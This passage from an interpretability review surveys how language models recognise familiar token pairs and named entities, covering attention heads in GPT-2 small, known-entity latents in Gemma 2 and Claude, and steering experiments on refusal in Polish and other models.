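Such a relay cannot work within a single layer, because all the heads in a layer read the stream before any of them write to it. So if GPT-2 small recognises a three-token name in its first layer, the last token must attend directly to the earlier ones, as " Duty" may attend to " Call" in "Call of Duty".

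### Learning pairs in very small models

Researchers can watch tiny models learn pair statistics during training. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) generated sequences in which most characters followed fixed pair frequencies taken from Shakespeare, but a few "trigger" characters had successors that changed from one sequence to the next. The model could memorise the fixed pairs, but it had to learn each trigger's successor from earlier in the same sequence.

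A two-layer transformer learned the fixed pairs first and developed an induction head later. When the triggers were always the same characters, the model predicted a trigger's successor correctly more than 99% of the time once that trigger had appeared. A one-layer model did so only about 55% of the time.

Bietti and colleagues describe a weight matrix as an associative memory. If the input vectors $u_i$ are nearly orthogonal to each other, and so are the output vectors $v_j$, the matrix

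$$W = \sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top$$

stores a strength $\alpha_{ij}$ for each association. They also point out a limitation. The matrix maps $u_{\text{hot}}+u_{\text{dog}}$ to the sum of what it returns for each word, so it can't produce a separate vector for the pair. That requires a nonlinear step, such as an MLP.

In the follow-up *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) made a fixed "noise" token follow the trigger half the time. The model learned this association early and stored it mostly in the second layer's MLP. With that MLP removed, it predicted the correct successor from the context with a probability of about 0.98. They found a similar division in Pythia 1B. After "Madrid is located in", the full model gave "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. Simplifying an MLP weight matrix reduced "the" to 0.027 and raised "Spain"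 to 0.300.

These experiments concern prediction from the current token, which doesn't require a model to recognise a pair. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, isolated this ability in trained models, including GPT-2 small. They kept the embeddings and LayerNorm, then searched for a small set of other weights that would reproduce next-token frequencies based on the current token alone, with the remaining weights set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough whatever the model's size. In GPT-2 small, the best subnetwork's losses on individual tokens had a correlation of 0.979 with the losses from actual bigram statistics.

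The subnetworks were concentrated in the first MLP layer, which also contains neuron 0.2946. In Pythia 1B, 82% of the subnetwork's weights were in MLPs. Removing the subnetworks also drastically worsened the full models' predictions, which may help explain why GPT-2 does so badly without its first layer. Lad and colleagues connected the early layers with joining tokens, but some of the damage may come from losing simple next-token prediction.

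Predicting a third token from two earlier ones is closer to recognition, because the model often has to use the combination of the two. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied this in a two-layer transformer with eight heads per layer and no MLPs (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2025). They looked at multigrams, common sequences of typically three or four tokens that may have gaps between them.

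Researchers tracked each head's complexity during training by estimating how much the model's loss rises when the head's weights change slightly. In the second layer, heads that memorised many multigrams had higher complexity than heads that followed simple rules, such as induction.

At first, heads in both layers learned simple multigrams separately. Later, the first-layer heads lost some of these and began to support heads in the second layer. For example, late in training, a second-layer head that specialised in closing brackets and quotation marks relied on input from the first-layer heads when the brackets were nested, but hardly used it when they weren't. Wang and colleagues call this coordination a multigram circuit.

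The circuit shows that attention layers can handle fairly complex familiar sequences without any neurons. It also suggests that a first-layer head's final role may not be the one it learned first. Nobody has traced head 7 or neuron 0.2946 through GPT-2 small's training, so head 7 might have predicted common pairs at first and only later become useful for recognising them.

### Heads with several functions

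A head that joins tokens may also have other functions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for examining attention heads on a wide range of text. In Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, they found an early head that attends from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and from one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width.

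The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, but examples didn't fully describe any of them. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 the same way, yet when the researchers varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Head 7 in GPT-2 small could have similar exceptions that wouldn't appear in a list of successful pairs.

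A head can keep such functions separate more easily than a neuron can. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings. A head can write in many directions, so its output for a year can differ from its output for a word. Head 7's matches for names and word fragments might therefore remain distinct in the residual stream, even though neuron 0.2946 reduces them to one number.

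Luger and colleagues looked at one pair of attending and attended tokens at a time. They acknowledge that this would miss any behaviour that depends on tokens competing for attention, and they don't know how common that is. Competition is central to the proposed mechanism in GPT-2 small, so their method could find which tokens head 7 matches but not the effect of spreading its attention.

One function can also be spread over several heads. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained replacements for the attention layers of Pythia 160M and Llama 3.1 8B. In Pythia, about 6,000 small units replaced each layer's 12 heads, with 64 active at any token. Each unit writes in only one direction, which makes it easier to interpret. Some units had narrow roles, such as responding when the previous token was "can" or "could".

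About 25% of the units corresponded to behaviour spread across several original heads. In GPT-2 small, heads 3 and 4 might likewise contribute to the match between " Albert" and " Einstein", even though it is easiest to see in head 7. Training the same kind of replacement for GPT-2 small's first layer could show whether they do.

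## What do later layers do with a familiarity signal?

Neuron 0.2946 can affect GPT-2 small's predictions only if a later component uses its output. In the three-check account of the neuron, a recognition signal might let the model ignore interference between pairs that it stores in overlapping directions.

### Interference between stored pairs

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions in it can all be at right angles to each other. If a model represents many thousands of pairs, their directions must overlap. A component that reads the direction for one pair then also picks up a small signal from other pairs. Training can push the directions of two familiar pairs apart if confusing them raises the loss, but it has few opportunities to do this for "hot cat", which hardly ever occurs.

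In an invented example, a later neuron reads the "hot dog" direction and helps the model recall that a hot dog is food. The recognition signal adds 1.0 to the neuron's input for every familiar token pair.

| Pair | Reading along the "hot dog" direction | Recognition signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hot dog" | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| "real estate" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| "hot cat" | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

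Without the recognition signal, the best threshold is 0.8, halfway between the readings for "hot dog" and "hot cat", and an error of 0.2 in the reading can cause a mistake. With the signal, the best threshold is 1.55, and an error must reach 0.45 to cause one.

The signal could help only from the second layer on, because all the neurons in an MLP layer read the residual stream before any of them write to it. It also wouldn't help with any glitch pair that activates the recognition neuron.

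The hypothesis is plausible because most neighbouring tokens in ordinary text don't form an expression, so interference from unfamiliar pairs could be common even though each pair is rare. But a transformer might not need a recognition signal. Gurnee and colleagues' work on sparse probing found that an idealised model of neurons detecting token sequences in superposition predicts large input weights and large negative biases. Such a neuron activates only on strong evidence for its sequence, so it can filter out many partial matches by itself.

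Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis. A researcher could test it by switching off neuron 0.2946 and checking whether later neurons that respond to particular pairs start firing on unfamiliar pairs.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma 2

There is more evidence about later layers in larger models, but it concerns named entities, not token pairs in general. Ferrando and colleagues studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using the recall test described earlier to sort entities into known and unknown. They looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were active at the last token of known names but not unknown ones, or the reverse.

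Let $f^{\text{known}}$ and $f^{\text{unknown}}$ be the shares of known and unknown entities on which a latent is active. Its separation scores are

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}} \qquad s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}$$

A latent that is active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.7. To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across players, films, cities and songs, and chose the latent with the highest one. They excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. This is much stricter than the ten-pair search for neuron 0.2946, which had no check on ordinary text.

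In the 2B model, the scores rose until around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. Latents in earlier layers separated the groups less well and tended to work for only some types of entity. The best unknown-entity latent responded to "Wilson Brown", "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often.

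### From recognition to refusal

Ferrando and colleagues then tested whether the latents affect the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about things it doesn't know. They steered the model by adding a multiple of a latent's direction $d$ to the residual stream:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

The steering was applied at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. Steering with the unknown-entity latent made the 2B model refuse almost 100% of questions about all four types of entity. It also refused to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly, and in one example the model made up a birth date for Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

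They also removed the unknown-entity direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests refusal normally depends on something in that direction. But the edit affects every layer and token, so it may also have disrupted other uses of the direction.

The latents also influence factual recall. In Gemma 2 2B, head 5 of layer 18 and head 3 of layer 20 help move an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention to the entity, even when it was known, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it.

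In Gemma 2, a familiarity signal already in the residual stream changes how later heads attend. The proposed order is the opposite in GPT-2 small's first layer, where head 7's attention pattern helps produce the familiarity signal.

### Refusal as the default

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a related mechanism in Claude Haiku 3.5. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of such a person. They traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activated this group, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened the activation.

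When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features. Artificially activating the known-answer features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport.

Both studies found separate features for known and unknown entities, and changing these features affected whether the model answered. The work on Claude also describes how the two kinds interact. The model refuses by default, and recognising the entity cancels the refusal. Head 7 is loosely similar, since its attention stays spread out unless a good match focuses it.

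The paper acknowledges that its account of Claude is incomplete. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Interventions also had to be quite strong relative to the features' normal activations to have interesting effects.

A recognised name can also lead to a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. Some known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Claude decline to answer. Claude may have recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall any of his papers.

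### Does the signal matter at its natural strength?

Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors that had about twice the norm of the residual stream. An effect at that strength doesn't show that the model normally relies on the latent. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore tested the same latents at values that occur on real questions.

They paired each question about an unknown entity with a matched question about a known one. In the installation test, they copied the latent's value from the unknown question into the known one and measured how often the model abstained, meaning that it gave no substantive answer. They then calculated how much of the normal difference in abstention the copy had transferred:

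$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{A_{\text{copied}} - A_{\text{known}}}{A_{\text{unknown}} - A_{\text{known}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{known}}$ and $A_{\text{unknown}}$ are the normal abstention rates on known and unknown questions, and $A_{\text{copied}}$ is the rate on known questions after the copy. If a model normally abstains on 10% of known questions and 60% of unknown ones, and the copy raises the rate on known questions to 15%, the share transferred is 0.1.

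Che and Li reproduced the strong steering effect in Gemma 2 2B, but abstention barely changed when they set the unknown-entity latent to a value within its natural range. Setting either the known-entity or the unknown-entity latent to its natural values transferred only a small fraction of the normal difference. A separately fitted refusal direction did have an effect at natural values, so the method can detect larger effects.

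These results weaken the claim that the latent alone controls refusal, but they don't rule out a contribution. Refusal could require several signals at once, so removing one might prevent it even though adding that signal to a known question does little. That would explain both the weak effect of adding the latent and the drop in refusals when Ferrando and colleagues removed the direction from the weights.

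The latent may also capture only part of the model's familiarity signal, so Che and Li tried a direction calculated from the difference between the average activations on known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing its values had a strong effect, but removing them had a weak one. Restoring the direction after an earlier edit had changed the model's behaviour didn't reverse much of the change, as it should have if other parts of the model carrying the same information explained this pattern. In Gemma, removal worked better than installation, so even the better-supported directions don't have the same role in both models.

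### Familiar names and wrong answers

A model that recognises a name may still lack the facts needed to answer a question about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) measured both recognition and factual knowledge in four models from Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The test used athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous, 42 real but obscure and 42 invented entities in each group.

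Brzezinka asked the model questions such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence." and tested whether a linear probe could tell famous from invented entities using the activations at the last token of the prompt. For the athletes, Brzezinka also sampled five answers per name and had another language model judge them. Under the strict rubric, an athlete counts as correct only if all five answers pass a simple factual check. A softer rubric also requires all five to pass but tolerates omissions and cut-off answers.

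| Model | Probe AUROC, famous vs. invented | Strictly correct, of 42 famous athletes | Correct under the softer rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 | 16 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 | 24 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model's activations separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model never gets all five answers right under strict grading. In many of its wrong answers, it identifies the athlete correctly but invents achievements. The strict counts are somewhat too low because the judge could reject an answer just for hitting the length limit. The more lenient counts still rise substantially with model size.

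Telling celebrities from people who don't exist is so easy that even a better familiarity signal could hardly raise the probe's score. The flat scores therefore don't show that the signal stops improving at 1.5 billion parameters.

Brzezinka also tested whether a model's activations could predict which famous athletes it would answer correctly about. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 in the 11B model, but results were inconsistent across the four models, and each was based on only 42 athletes. How much a model's five answers varied in meaning predicted correctness more consistently, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. However, that test also included the obscure and invented athletes, so it partly tested familiarity.

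Ferrando and colleagues had also found a signal for errors distinct from their entity latents. In an earlier Gemma chat model, they excluded refusals and looked for latents whose activations differed between correct and incorrect answers. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activated on phrases about missing information, such as "for reasons unknown".

### Ruling out odd-looking names

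An invented name may be an unusual string of tokens, so a probe could succeed by detecting odd spelling instead of unfamiliarity. The neuron search in GPT-2 small had a similar problem because its two lists differed in capitalization.

To check whether odd spelling explains why the Bielik models respond differently to invented names, Brzezinka also tested obscure real entities, whose names have normal Polish spelling. An unsupervised measure of how activity is spread across neurons separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. It separated famous from invented athletes no better, at 0.95 to 0.98, so odd spelling can't be the main explanation.

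The same measure also separated obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. A pure familiarity signal would score about 0.5 if the model knew nothing about either group. The appearance of the names may therefore affect the measure, although the models could also be slightly familiar with some of the obscure athletes. The number of tokens in a name separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.68, so length alone explains little.

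In a second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) matched real and invented names more closely in token count, so length was almost useless for telling them apart. A classifier that saw only short character sequences still reached an AUROC of 0.79. Probes on the activations of the largest model from each of four families reached 0.86 to 0.93. Spelling therefore reveals a lot about whether a name is real, but the activations contain more information than spelling alone.

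These controls don't isolate the fit between the parts of a name. The surname in "Roman Lewandowicz" is less familiar on its own than "Lewandowski", even though a Polish reader would find the full name plausible. Swapping the first names of famous athletes, as in "LeBron Jordan" and "Michael James", would keep the same parts and change only how they are paired. This test would be the closest equivalent to the "hot estate" and "real dog" test suggested for GPT-2 small.

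### Familiarity by degree

The second study also tested whether familiarity is all-or-nothing. Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish entities, divided them into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented ones. The twelve models came from Bielik, PLLuM (another Polish family), Gemma 4 and Qwen3.

In the Polish-adapted models, the probe's score rose with page views, and average rank correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, the correlation was at most 0.11. Additional training on Polish text seems to explain the difference. The correlation was 0.10 in Mistral NeMo and 0.28 in PLLuM's 12B version, which was made from Mistral NeMo by training it further on Polish.

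The search through GPT-2 small's token pairs assumed a sharp boundary between known and unknown. If familiarity is graded there too, the number of pairs a model "knows" depends on where the researcher sets the threshold. But the probe's training may exaggerate the gradation, because the probe learned to separate only the three most popular groups from invented names.

Models also differ in what they do with the signal. In the first study, the Bielik models refused twice and hedged once in 2,520 answers about athletes, even though two-thirds of the athletes were obscure or invented. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. On the larger dataset, it refused in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but in only 3% of those about cities, so familiarity can't be all that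 determines whether it answers.

Brzezinka tested the signal's effect by steering Gemma 4 12B along the difference between its average activations on known and unfamiliar athletes. Steering towards "unfamiliar" at layer 30 raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent made-up biographies instead.

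The added vector was about 39% as long as the residual stream in the first case and 13% in the second. Both additions are much smaller than the one Ferrando and colleagues used, though Brzezinka applied them at every token, including those the model generated. They may still exceed the range that occurs naturally along that direction.

Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal in Polish. But they made the output incoherent at the strengths where the familiarity direction had its full effect, so this is a weak control. Brzezinka also calculated the familiarity direction from the same athletes used to test it. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's own familiarity signal normally does so.

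Steering against a separate refusal direction at layer 44 had a more limited effect. It halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes but had no effect on famous ones. The refusal direction differed clearly from that of the familiarity signal, which fits the idea that name recognition and refusal are separate steps.

### The missing path from early layers

No published work appears to trace a path from first-layer pair recognition to these middle-layer directions, though several studies cover parts of it. Ferrando and colleagues found that early attention heads in Gemma 2 merge a name into its last token before later heads retrieve its attributes. They didn't show which of those early heads, if any, activate the known-entity latent.

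The Claude study linked the unfamiliar-name features to the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin", and the known-entity features to features for Michael Jordan. But its tracing method holds attention patterns fixed, so it can't show why a head would attend from a surname to the right first name, as head 7 seems to do in GPT-2 small.

The early entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B affect later recall, but each identifies a particular entity instead of signalling familiarity in general. The cell for Barack Obama was also the top-ranked one for most misspellings of his name, and other entities' cells stayed the same for acronyms and translations of their names. A fixed match between two tokens couldn't produce these results alone. Gemma's unknown-entity latent responds to the misspelling "Michael Joordan", so a model might identify a misspelt name and still represent it as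 unfamiliar, although these two results come from different models.

Information about an entity's identity seems to form early. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well the activations for different mentions of an entity cluster. The clusters were clearest about 20% of the way through the models, which corresponds to layers 6 to 8 of Llama 2 7B. At layer 0, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but by layer 8 they were separate. However, Sakata and colleagues gave the models each sentence twice and used the activations from the second mention, so those activations could draw on the whole sentence and not just the name.

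The direction in Llama 2 7B that predicts successful word rebuilding may be another intermediate step, but its connection to known-entity directions is equally unclear.

Gemma 2 2B would be a good model for tracing the path, because researchers have already located its known-entity latent in layer 13. They could run the model on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron Jordan", copy the output of one early head at " Jordan" from the first run into the second, and measure how much the latent's activation rises. Repeating this for every early head and many swapped names would show which heads supply the signal. They could then check whether those heads focus on the first name only when it fits the surname, as head 7 does in GPT-2 small.
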